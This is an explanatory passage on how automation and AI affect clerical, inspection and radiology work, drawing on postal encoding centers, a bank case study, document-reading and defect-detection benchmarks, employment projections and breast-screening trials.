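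Machines also became able to read text. The best evidence of how this affected jobs comes from the postal service and a large bank, both of which used software far less capable than today's.

### The postal encoding centers

In the early 1990s, US mail-sorting machines could read fewer than half of addresses. When a machine couldn't read an address, it sent a picture of the envelope over a telephone line to a remote encoding center. A keyer typed enough of the address for the software to work out a barcode, and another machine printed the barcode on the envelope. GAO's *Postal Service* (1995), a report by the congressional audit office, put a keyer's typical speed at about 750 images an hour and the cost at a little under three cents an image.

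The centers employed about 32,000 keyers at one time, according to The Postal Record. The machines then improved quickly. They sorted 2% of hand-addressed mail without a person in 1997 and 53% in 1999, according to *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (Mayer, 1999). The Postal Service hired Lockheed Martin to raise the rate to 80%, under a contract worth up to $153.8 million. Keying the 19 billion images of 1997 would have cost about $535 million at 1995 prices, so the contract cost less than four months of keying.

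The first center closed in September 1999. By the end of 2001, 30 of the 55 had closed because of better recognition, according to USPS's *2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* (2001). The number still open fell to 20 in 2002, 12 in 2006 and three in 2009 (*Chapter 2*, *Chapter 2 Postal Operations* and *Network Optimization*, in later annual reports). Since 2014, only the center in Salt Lake City has been open.

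| Year | Centers | Images keyed per day | Staff | Read by machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 55 | 52 million | About 32,000 at the peak | 2% of hand-addressed mail |
| 2015 | 1 | 5.5 million | 1,600 | 99% of letters, 80% of packages |
| 2022 | 1 | 3 million | 870 | |
| 2024 | 1 | 2.3 million | 730 | 99% of addresses |

The 2015 figures are from The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), and the 2024 figures are from USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). The daily figures for 1997 and 2015 are annual totals divided by 365.

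Keyers got only slightly faster, from about 750 images an hour in 1995 to 879 in 2022. The number of images fell by 96%, and the number of jobs fell with it. This was partly because people sent fewer handwritten letters, a reason USPS also gives. But letter writing could hardly have halved between 1997 and 1999, so better machines must explain most of the early drop.

The last center stayed open because it took on new work. It took over change-of-address mail, packages and customs declarations, and its keyers have also labeled images for training AI. In 2022 it was hiring 100 more people. It still gets addresses with the lines in the wrong order or a house number split between two lines. One keyer got a letter for "the yellow house across from the gas station." It had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the local post office in case somebody there knew the house.

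The Postal Service repeatedly misjudged how long it would need the keying. In 1991 it expected better machines to replace the keying eventually. In 1995 it planned up to 75 centers with no end date, but four years later it was closing them. When the Salt Lake City center opened in 1994, managers expected it to last ten years, but it was still open on its 30th anniversary in 2024.

### Two floors of a bank

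Autor, Levy and Murnane studied a bank they call Cabot Bank, one of the 20 largest in the United States. In 1994 it began photographing checks and using software to read the amounts. The technology narrowed jobs on one floor and broadened them on another.

Downstairs, in deposit processing, each proof machine operator used to handle a batch of checks from start to finish. She removed the staples, typed in the amounts, compared the total with the deposit slip and looked for the mistake if they differed. After the change, the software read the amounts it could, and the bank split the rest of the work into three jobs. Preparers removed staples and turned the checks to face the same way. Keyers typed the amounts that the software couldn't read, and image balancers tracked down mismatches on a screen. The bank divided the work this way on the equipment vendor's advice. The division made sense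 because workers could easily pass images to one another.

Upstairs, clerks dealt with the roughly 3% of checks that had a problem, such as an overdraft or a request to stop payment. At first, each clerk handled only one kind of problem. A customer who stopped payment on a check could pay both a stop-payment fee and an overdraft fee, because no single clerk saw the whole case. Managers asked the clerks what annoyed them about their work, then had each clerk handle every kind of problem for a particular set of accounts.

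| | Downstairs: deposits | Upstairs: problem checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs before | One broad job | Several narrow jobs |
| Jobs after | Three narrow jobs | One broad job |
| Staff for the same work | 67 → 53 per million checks | 650 → 470 for 65,000 problem checks a day |
| Hourly pay, 1998 dollars | $10.03 → between $9.51 and $13.50 | $10.64 → $13.50 |

The software read about 57% of the checks in 1999, but the labor needed per check downstairs fell by only 21%. Typing legible amounts was only one part of the old job, and people still had to do other tasks, such as removing staples. An employer shouldn't expect the share of labor saved to match the share of documents a tool can read.

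Upstairs, most of the reduction in staff came from reorganizing the work. The bank did this before the imaging system was ready, and the number of staff needed fell from 650 to 530, which surprised the managers. Imaging then reduced it to 470. About two thirds of the reduction therefore required no new technology, although managers might not have reorganized if the imaging system hadn't been on its way. Other banks installed the same technology and kept the narrow jobs, which suggests that this bank chose to create broader ones and the technology didn't require them.

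Cabot laid nobody off. Downstairs, the bank processed one million checks a night in 1988 and 2.8 million in 1998, and the staff there grew from 67 to 148. At the old productivity it would have needed about 188. Most of the extra checks came from banks that Cabot had bought, so this growth is not evidence that cheaper processing created demand, and clerks at those banks may have lost their jobs. Upstairs, about 30% of the staff left every year anyway, so the bank could shrink the department by not replacing them. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that high school graduates had held almost all of the 180 jobs that disappeared upstairs. Managers filled the broader jobs partly with people who had been to college.

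### How well machines read documents now

AI models now read clean pages with few errors. The most widely used public test of document reading is OmniDocBench, according to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026). Its current version has 1,651 pages of ten types, and the overall score averages a model's results on text, formulas and tables. OvisOCR2, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, scores 96.6 out of 100, and two other small models score almost 97.

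Scores are much lower on messier pages. On a harder version called Wild-OmniDocBench, five specialized models score between 77 and 85, according to the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026). The best of them, GLM-OCR, averages 59 on another benchmark, in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), and falls from 64 on clean pages to 55 on real-world ones. These scores are hard to apply to clerks' work, since few clerks type formulas, but they show that a score of 97 on one set of documents doesn't guarantee a similar score on another.

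The Bangladeshi land records are a better guide to difficult handwriting. Munim and colleagues compared their small trained model with commercial ones on pages from villages it had not seen. The table gives the average score per field and the share of characters a reviewer would have to change, for index pages and full records:

| System | Field score | Characters to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model trained on these records | 95% and 97% | 2% and 4% |
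| Claude Opus 5.5, given two examples | 79% and 81% | 10% and 12% |
| Older recognition software plus a language model | 9% and 29% | 91% and 66% |

With the older software, clerks would have had to retype most of each page, so some handwriting has only recently become worth processing by machine. Training examples mattered more than model size. The trained model scored 93% on both kinds of page with only 6,000 training pages, and a model more than twice as large did no better. The training examples were pages that data entry clerks had transcribed in earlier years.

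Deciding which results need no human check is harder than reading the page. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, researchers at the Singapore bank OCBC tested two general-purpose models on invoices and advertising order forms. They wanted software to accept as many fields as possible while keeping errors among the accepted fields to 10% or less. When they relied on the models' stated confidence, the software could accept at most 7% of fields. Asking the same model five times didn't help much, because it often gave the same wrong answer each time. Adding other checks, such as whether a second model agreed and whether the net amount plus tax equaled the total, raised the share to 49–72%.

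Those figures are for an error rate of 10%, which is far too high for paying suppliers. A stricter limit would let fewer fields through without review. An invoice also needs a person if any of its important fields does, so the share of whole invoices that need no review would be lower than the share of fields. The researchers note that in most financial institutions, having people check the extracted fields is still most of the cost of processing each document.

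People still read bad handwriting, in which similar digits are easy to confuse, and pages with unfamiliar layouts. They also do checks that involve more than reading the page. When staff in Bangladesh review a full record, they compare the owners' names with national identity records. If the two sources disagree, reading the page more accurately won't settle which is right.

### Cost per page

A US keyer on median pay costs about $29 an hour with benefits, so a page that takes three minutes to type costs $1.44. Claude Opus 5.5 read the Bangladeshi pages for two to four cents each at list prices. The small local model used at most 0.25 kWh of electricity per 1,000 pages, which costs a few cents at most.

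Nearly all the remaining cost is the labor of checking the AI's drafts. Operators in Bangladesh worked about three times as fast with drafts from the local model. If a US clerk sped up as much, the labor would cost 48 cents a page instead of $1.44, and a further fall in the price of AI would save the clerk's employer very little.

Preparing the tool can also be fairly cheap. Typing 6,000 pages just to train it, at three minutes each, would cost an office about $8,600. An office that already has typed records and scans of the originals could avoid most of that cost. It would still need someone to train the model and connect it to the office's database, which may cost more than the typing.

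### What became of the clerks

Good evidence on what displaced keyers earned later is hard to find. The postal closures are well documented, but the records cover what the Postal Service offered workers, not where they ended up. Temporary staff worked 89% of the keying hours in 1994–95 and earned $9.74 an hour with few benefits. Permanent keyers started at $11.44 an hour with health insurance and a pension.

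When the closures began, a postal executive said the service could no longer afford to let the staff shrink as people left. A union agreement covered the transfer of permanent keyers, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Phase I Remote Encoding Center Consolidation* (2000). The service agreed only to consider temporary staff for other temporary jobs nearby or at another center. Managers could apply for management vacancies anywhere in the country, but lost their jobs if they didn't find one in time.

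Cabot Bank's proof machine operators did better. After 36 hours of classes and two weeks of help from an experienced colleague, most of them became image balancers, a job that paid about 10% more. But their employer was growing and needed them. Telephone operators, who more often ended up in lower-paying work or without a job, may be a closer parallel for a clerk whose office closes.

About 74% of US keyers are women, according to Data USA. The women are 44 on average and the men 37, so many have decades of work ahead of them. About a fifth of keyers have a bachelor's degree, which is more education than the job requires and could help them move to other office work, but that work may also be at risk. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that 8.5% of women's jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 3.9% of men's. The European Training Foundation's *The Impact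 of AI on Labour Markets* (2026) gives women's large share of clerical and administrative jobs as one reason AI could widen inequality between men and women.

There is also little measured evidence about keyers in India and the Philippines, where foreign companies have sent much of their office work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put high exposure to AI at 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones, but these averages include farmers and street vendors, so they don't describe a company in Manila that types forms for American insurers. Such a company may lose that work if its clients' software starts reading the forms.

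Low wages give these keyers some protection. If a clerk earns $3 an hour, a page that takes three minutes to type costs 15 cents, and the commercial model's price of two to four cents is no longer negligible. A local model would still be almost free to run. In Bangladesh, the land records office has too few staff to digitize its old registers, and millions of scanned pages are waiting. The tool can help clerks there get through more of the backlog, so they need not lose their jobs to it before the backlog is cleared.

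### How much further the decline could go without better AI

Customers typing their own data and companies replacing paper need no AI progress at all, and they would continue to reduce keying if capabilities leveled off. The tools that already exist could also take over much more of it. A rough range for the next ten years is:

| Assumption | Change in the number of US keyers |
| --- | --- |
| The 2022–2025 rate of decline continues | −19% |
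| Official projection, 2025–2035 | −25.5% |
| Half of keying moves to drafts as good as Bangladesh's | −27% |
| The 2000–2019 rate of decline continues | −39% |
| All keying moves to such drafts | −59% |

The two estimates for drafts assume that clerks work three times as fast on the pages with drafts. They also assume, as in the earlier example, that labor is half the cost, customers get the whole saving and the demand elasticity is 0.5. For clerks inside a company like the food wholesaler, whose customers don't buy more because typing is cheaper, the declines would be 33% and 67%.

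The official projection therefore doesn't depend on better models. If demand stayed the same, employers could cut the number of keyers by a quarter by moving only about 38% of today's keying to checked drafts. This estimate relies on a timing test with four operators and one type of document, so it could easily be too high or too low. The switch should save more time on clean invoices than on old handwriting, because many invoices need only a glance or no check. An office that receives a few copies each of hundreds of different forms would probably save less.

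The decline could reach about half if most employers adopted existing tools, though that would probably take many years. A much larger decline would require software that employers trust to enter difficult documents without a person checking. Better checks around existing models, as in the OCBC tests, could provide some of that trust, but the rest would have to come from models that make fewer mistakes.

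## Factory inspection: what happened to the inspectors

Data entry clerks get most fields right, so software that replaces them has to be very accurate. Inspectors are much less reliable. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports error rates of 20–30% for most visual inspection tasks, although people make as few as one error in 1,000 on the simplest accept-or-reject tasks. The 20–30% range comes from a 1975 source. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, still gives that range for poor working conditions and gives 3–10% for the best conditions.

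Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for US nuclear weapons, tested 82 inspectors on 140 precision parts. The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the good ones, according to See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*. At those rates, they would miss 15 defective parts and reject 3,465 good ones in the earlier example of 10,000 parts with 100 defects. The hypothetical tool in that example missed two and wrongly flagged 495.

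Inspectors in most factories probably reject fewer good parts than this, because people who check nuclear weapons have a strong reason to reject anything doubtful. See and colleagues also note that misses are usually much more common than false alarms.

The panel recommends no more than two hours of continuous inspection, because inspectors tire and their attention declines. Inspectors also miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much.

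Inspection also becomes less effective as defects become rarer. An inspector who looks at a part every five seconds for an eight-hour shift checks 5,760 parts a day. If one part in a million is defective, a defective one comes past about once every 174 shifts, or eight months, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare. Factories with such low defect rates therefore monitor the production process instead. If the average diameter of a part starts to drift, engineers can correct the machine before it makes a bad part, which reduces the need for inspectors without any AI.

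Employers can't easily solve the problem by hiring people with a talent for inspection. A Sandia team ran seven studies with more than 1,000 airport security officers, who do a similar job with X-ray images of bags. No test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the differences in their accuracy.

Inspectors have to find a suspicious spot and then decide whether it is a defect. They are more likely to fail at the search than at the decision, so it can make sense to have software search and a person decide. In a 1983 study of jet engine roller bearings, neither unaided people nor a fully automated system was effective. In a 1993 study, combinations of people, sensors and computers usually did better than any of them alone.

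### Fixed rules and labeled defects

The oldest automated method compares each part with stored measurements or a picture of a good part. It is common in electronics, where a machine can check every component and solder joint on a circuit board.

Normal variation between good parts can set off false alarms, and the problem is worse for circuit boards because each one has many places to check. Suppose a board has 500 joints and the machine wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. If the errors are independent, about 39% of perfect boards will have at least one false alarm, and someone will have to check those boards.

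In *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?*, Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of comparison on ultrasound images of electronic parts from real production. They lined up each image with a reference image and subtracted one from the other. The method couldn't pick out cracks and hollow spots because the parts and the recordings varied too much.

A network trained on labeled images did much better, with an F2 score of 0.82. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of defects a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are real, giving more weight to catching defects. A tool that caught 90% of defects, with 40% of its alarms false, would score about 0.82.

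Even here, only 32 of the 263 images in the test set showed defective parts. A detector trained to recognize cracks may also miss a kind of defect that was absent from its training images.

### Detectors that learn from good parts

A detector that needs only photos of good parts avoids the shortage of defect examples. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one. It uses a general vision network, without retraining it, to turn each small patch of a photo into a list of numbers, and stores a varied selection of these lists from good parts. It then scores each patch of a new photo by how much it differs from the closest stored match, and flags patches that score above a threshold. To set the threshold, the software scores a separate set of good photos, takes the score that 95% of their patches fall below, and raises it by 30–50%.

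Researchers test such detectors on public collections of images. MVTec AD, from the machine vision company MVTec, covers 15 kinds of products and materials. The best detectors now make almost no mistakes on it. Its successor, MVTec AD 2, has eight harder scenarios, including shiny cans, transparent vials and loose grains of rice, photographed under varied lighting. MVTec keeps some of the answers secret so that developers can't adjust their software to them.

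Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, trained the same method separately on MVTec AD and MVTec AD 2. A defective image got a higher score than a good one 99.7% of the time on MVTec AD, but only 63.4% of the time on MVTec AD 2. Guessing would give 50%. The method's standard settings were also no longer the best ones on MVTec AD 2, so a factory can't assume that settings chosen on an easy benchmark will suit its own parts.

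SuperADD does better than earlier detectors on the hard test, but its results vary a great deal between products. The scores below, from the secret part of the test, measure how well the area the software marks matches the actual defect:

| Product | Lighting as in training | Mixed lighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabric | 88% | 86% |
| Rice | 74% | 74% |
| Walnuts | 71% | 69% |
| Fruit jelly | 68% | 68% |
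| Vials | 64% | 64% |
| Sheet metal | 56% | 55% |
| Wall plugs | 26% | 18% |
| Cans | 12% | 0.4% |
| Average | 57% | 54% |

The best detector of the previous year averaged 54% and 51%. An average of 57% doesn't mean that the software misses 43% of defects. In one sheet metal photo, it marked only part of the scratch, but that would be enough to take the piece off the line.

SuperADD scores only three points lower on average under new lighting, perhaps because its developers varied the brightness of the training images. An older detector, EfficientAD, fell from 15% to 8%. Roming and colleagues report that SuperADD still often fails to detect very thin scratches, single hairs in fruit jelly, and missing pieces, such as a bit broken off a wall plug. A missing piece is hard to detect because each patch of the photo can look normal even when the part as a whole is defective. Small size alone doesn't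 explain these failures, since the software finds tiny defects in rice.

### Why benchmark scores overstate results on a line

Benchmark photos are often tidier than the images from factory cameras. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in the MVTec AD benchmark with random textures, and the scores of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 points. The detectors' ranking sometimes changed too, so the best detector on the benchmark may not be the best on a cluttered production line.

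Changes in camera angle and lighting can hurt a detector's performance more. According to *SPARC* (2026), a widely used detector called PatchCore scored 99.1% on MVTec AD but 71.0% on a dataset in which the background, lighting and viewpoint changed after training. Some of that gap comes from differences in the products and defects, but comparisons within the second dataset confirm that a new viewpoint alone lowers scores substantially.

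Defects are also far more common in benchmarks than on a production line. In the part of MVTec AD that Baeuerle and colleagues used, 76 of 329 images showed a defect. If the tool in the 10,000-part example inspected all 329, about 85% of its alarms would be real, compared with one in six on the production line.

Some published results depend on information that a factory wouldn't have. SuperADD's predecessor set its threshold for each product using the correct answers for the test images. A factory has to choose the threshold before it knows which parts are bad.

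However, the hard benchmark could be too pessimistic for a well-run line, because a factory can fix the lamp and camera in place, keep out daylight, and adjust the software to a single product. These measures don't help much to detect a hair-thin scratch.

### General-purpose models

Baeuerle and colleagues, who work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the manufacturer Bosch, also tested whether a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could find defects from a written prompt and one picture of a good part. Its F2 score was 0.99 on MVTec AD images of carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood, but only 0.37 on the ultrasound images, below the 0.41 that a tool would have scored by flagging every image. More detailed instructions, written with the engineers who run the process, lowered Gemini's score to 0.31.

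This is likely because carpets and wood are common in the photos that such models learn from, while ultrasound images of electronic parts are rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also old by the standards of December 2026, and newer models may well do better on the same images. These scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do. They are better evidence that success on a public benchmark doesn't carry over to unusual images.

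*LDU-Bench* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, also found uneven abilities. It used images from chip production, where engineers need to know a defect's shape, position and likely cause as well as whether there is one. General-purpose models were fairly reliable at sorting defective images from good ones, but this didn't consistently carry over to the other tasks. They may therefore be useful for a first check before they can do the rest of the engineer's review.

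Small defects can disappear when an image is shrunk before analysis. Many vision models first reduce an image to 336 pixels or fewer on each side, according to *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026). In a photo 640 pixels wide, that shrinks a two-pixel-wide scratch to about one pixel. A factory can avoid this by cutting the photo into overlapping tiles, as SuperADD does, but then it has to process several images per part. The same paper warns that models write fluent reports with wrong maintenance codes or references to procedures that don't exist.

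Many factories also don't want to send pictures of their products to another company's computers, and the computers beside a production line often can't run a large model. *RobustMAD* (2026) gives both as reasons to develop smaller models for inspection. An open-weight model would solve the privacy problem if the factory had the hardware to run it.

### Two plants that kept their inspectors

Two US nuclear weapons plants in the panel paper by See and colleagues automated some inspection work but not all of it. At one of them, the Kansas City National Security Campus, automated optical inspection improved the checking of flat components and flat surfaces, but the plant did not yet trust it with three-dimensional shapes.

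At the Pantex Plant in Texas, which assembles and takes apart weapons, people inspect cables, components and tools before each use. They also check parts for surface cracks by eye, using a liquid dye that makes the cracks visible. Studies have found a detection rate of only around 50% for this method. The plant still considered automation impractical for its small volumes, so poor human accuracy alone isn't enough to make a factory automate.

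See and colleagues give no before-and-after figures for misses, false alarms, throughput or staff at either plant. Their paper is from 2017, and both plants are unusual because they handle few parts and the consequences are very serious if something goes wrong. A faucet factory could gain much more from cameras.

The panel also warns that inspectors' attention can decline further when a machine takes over the search, because watching a machine is more passive than examining parts. A factory that keeps an inspector to catch defects the machine misses may therefore get less protection than it expects.

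### A forecast decline that didn't happen

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of US inspectors, testers, sorters, samplers and weighers would fall by 11% between 2016 and 2026, from 520,700 to about 465,000. It cited automated inspection equipment as a main reason, according to CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Quality Control Inspectors*, which reproduces the Bureau's text. By 2025, employment had instead risen 16% to 602,000. Changes in how the Bureau counts jobs could explain some of the increase, but are unlikely to explain all of the gap of 137,000 jobs between the projection and the 2025 count.

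Later projections became steadily less gloomy. MyFuture's *Inspectors, Testers, Sorters, Samplers, and Weighers* and DACC's *Quality Inspector*, a college's course page, quote two of them:

| Period | Projected change in jobs |
| --- | --- |
| 2016–2026 | −11% |
| 2023–2033 | −3% |
| 2024–2034 | Little or none |
| 2025–2035 | +3% |

In its latest projection, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects inspector jobs to grow by 15,200, to a total of 617,200 in 2035, and other production occupations not to grow. It still expects automation to reduce demand for some inspectors, for example because 3D scanners measure parts faster. But it expects people to keep testing products for taste, texture and performance.

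None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The number of inspectors depends on how much factories make, how much checking each product needs and how much of the checking people do. If tools saved 10% of the labor per check by 2035 and the amount of checking rose by 14%, the number of jobs would still grow by 2.5%. A small rise in output with no change in tools could produce the same job count.

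Trade can also eliminate US inspection jobs without any automation, because when a company moves production abroad, the inspection usually goes with it. Some of the work may come back when an importer checks the goods on arrival. Only 64% of inspectors work in manufacturing, and another 6% work in wholesale trade, so growth in the total number of inspectors could hide a decline on factory floors, or the reverse.

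Employers could cut these jobs fairly quickly. The Bureau expects about 66,700 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupations. If employers left a quarter of the openings unfilled, the number of inspectors would fall by about 2.5% a year without layoffs.

The lowest-paid inspectors may be the easiest to replace in this way, but an employer also saves less by replacing them with a machine. Inspectors employed in administrative and support services, which includes temporary staffing agencies, had median pay of $37,380 in May 2025, compared with $49,270 for those in manufacturing.

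### What happens to factories that adopt AI

The most detailed US evidence on AI in factories covers all of its uses, including quality control. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about 2017 and 2021, before general-purpose models were widely used. Only about 23% of plants used any AI in 2021, and most of those used little.

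Adopting AI usually lowered productivity at first. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index combining their various uses of AI were about 1.3% less productive than similar plants, after accounting for workers, equipment and management. A separate comparison that tracked the same firms between 2012 and 2017 found a loss of about 2%.

A third method estimated a productivity loss of 44%. It relied on plants using less AI if their managers reported a lack of AI expertise. The estimate applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having that expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants tended to have less digital data than others, so AI may have been unusually hard for them to use. The method also assumes that AI expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI, which the researchers tested in several ways but can't prove. The size of this loss is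 less convincing than the fact that all three methods found one.

The losses seem to come from reorganizing production. Plants that adopted AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and reduced their workforces. Older plants did worst, partly because they gave up practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with staff who weren't managers. McElheran and colleagues estimate that giving up these practices accounts for about half of their productivity loss. Inspectors are often the ones who notice a recurring defect and help find its cause. A plant that replaces them with a camera that only accepts or rejects parts could lose some of the same knowledge.

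Among firms that got through the difficult period, greater use of AI in 2017 was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over the next four years, while the manufacturing sector as a whole shrank by 1.5%. The comparison includes only firms that survived until 2021, so it leaves out any that AI helped put out of business. As with firms that adopt robots, the growing firms may also have taken customers from competitors.

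McElheran and colleagues can't see which workers left or which ones the firms hired later. If a plant replaced ten inspectors with cameras and hired ten technicians, the data would show no change in employment. The study is therefore evidence that AI didn't shrink the surviving factories, but not that inspectors kept their jobs.

### Short runs and small plants

When McElheran and colleagues asked plant managers what prevented or delayed the use of AI, 43% named cost, 28% had trouble finding a use for it, and only 12% named a lack of expertise. Cost is a particular problem for plants below the minimum viable scale, which can include even busy plants if their product runs are short.

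Suppose a machine shop pays $1,500 to set up a camera for each new kind of part, and an inspector needs 30 seconds to check each part by eye. With benefits, the inspector costs about $34 an hour, or 28 cents per part. Even if the camera needs no human help, it has to check about 5,300 parts of the same kind to recover its setup cost. For a run of 200 parts, checking by eye costs $56, compared with $1,500 to set up the camera.

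The shop may not have enough pictures either. MVTec AD provides an average of about 240 photos of good parts for each product, so a run of 200 parts could end before the shop had collected that many. Even detectors that need no retraining, such as SuperADD, must first store examples of good parts. McElheran and colleagues found that having AI expertise didn't lead to more use of AI in two groups: shops that make varied parts to order, and firms with a single site, which can't spread the cost over several plants.

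An inspector can start checking a new part after reading the drawing. Small plants have kept inspectors largely for this flexibility, even though they miss defects that a well-trained camera would catch on a long production run. Plants that make the same part for years have less reason to keep inspectors. In McElheran and colleagues' data, the initial productivity loss was also smaller in continuous-flow plants, which make a few products in large volumes.

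## Medical imaging: how much reading work AI saves

Breast cancer screening is the part of radiology most like factory inspection, because radiologists look through thousands of similar images for one disease and find it in only about five or six women in 1,000. The best evidence on how much work AI saves radiologists comes from this screening, so it is a weaker guide to the rest of their job.

A reading means one radiologist examining one patient's images. If AI halves the number of readings, reading time may fall by less than half, because AI may remove the quickest readings or slow down the others. Total working hours fall by an even smaller share, because radiologists also do biopsies, talk to other doctors and read other kinds of scans.

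### Four ways to use AI

A hospital can use AI to put urgent scans at the top of the queue, to mark suspicious areas, to replace one of two radiologists who would otherwise read the same scan, or to clear normal scans that no radiologist then reads. The possible savings are:

| Use of AI | Number of readings | Average time per reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering the queue | Same | Same |
| Marking findings | Same | Could fall or rise |
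| Replacing one of two readers | Falls by up to half | Could fall or rise |
| Clearing normal scans | Falls by the share cleared | Rises, because the harder scans remain |

AI that moves urgent scans up the queue can help a patient with a brain bleed get a diagnosis sooner, but the radiologist still reads every scan. AI that marks suspicious spots can shorten the search for a tumor or give the radiologist more spots to check. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that older software for marking mammograms led to more false alarms and higher costs, and that its use in screening ultimately could not be justified.

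AI can also add work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes arrangements in which two radiologists still read every mammogram and AI serves as a third reader. If the AI flags a mammogram as suspicious, the radiologists have to discuss it even if neither saw a problem. This can catch more cancers.

### Why double reading makes the saving possible

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, while in the United States usually only one does. A European program can therefore drop one reading and still have a radiologist read every mammogram, which a US clinic usually can't do.

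The second reading finds few additional cancers. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one additional cancer for about every 2,300 second readings, which take about 45 hours at a typical 50 readings an hour.

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tested whether AI could do the second reading. Two radiologists and an AI system assessed the same women's mammograms, so the researchers could compare combinations of readers. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women for further tests, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues' *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). AI alone did about as well as two radiologists, AuntMinnie reports. Replacing one reader would remove half of the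 ordinary readings, though radiologists would still have to discuss the cases that AI flagged.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

An AI product called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the mammogram without help and then looked at the software's marks on suspicious spots. The radiologists decided which women to recall.

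*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of readings and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* give the latest results, which are on interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one was due.

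| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%. Such a system can't save much more than this, because a radiologist still reads every mammogram. In a US clinic that uses single reading, the same rules would add about 7% more readings, because roughly that share of the women scored 10 and would need a second reader.

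Other programs may save less. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites non-randomized research in which AI reduced reading work by 34%.

The interval cancer results mainly show that reducing the number of readings was safe. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the trial ruled out a large increase but didn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but these comparisons are only descriptive.

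AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer, called overdiagnosis, can lead to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never do. But about half of those 23 were high-grade, and so less likely to be harmless. The next rounds of screening should show how many of the additional cancers AI only caught earlier.

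The trial did not measure reading time. In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues estimated that AI had saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming 50 readings an hour. On the same assumption, AI saved about 970 hours, or six months of work, over the full trial. The 83 additional recalls would offset about 42 of those hours if each took a radiologist half an hour.

MASAI's 16 radiologists worked at one center, with one make of mammography machine and one AI product. Fourteen had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read a mammogram alone. A program with less experienced staff might not be able to safely drop as many second readings.

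### The PRAIM study

PRAIM, a German study, was much larger but not randomized. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each mammogram, the radiologist chose whether to use the usual software or an AI viewer made by the company Vara. Two radiologists read every mammogram either way, so the study couldn't show a fall in the number of readings.

The AI system tagged 57% of the mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, there was a "safety net." The radiologist first read the mammogram without help, and if they judged it normal, an alert showed where to look again.

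After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled slightly fewer women with AI (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000), a difference that could be due to chance. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

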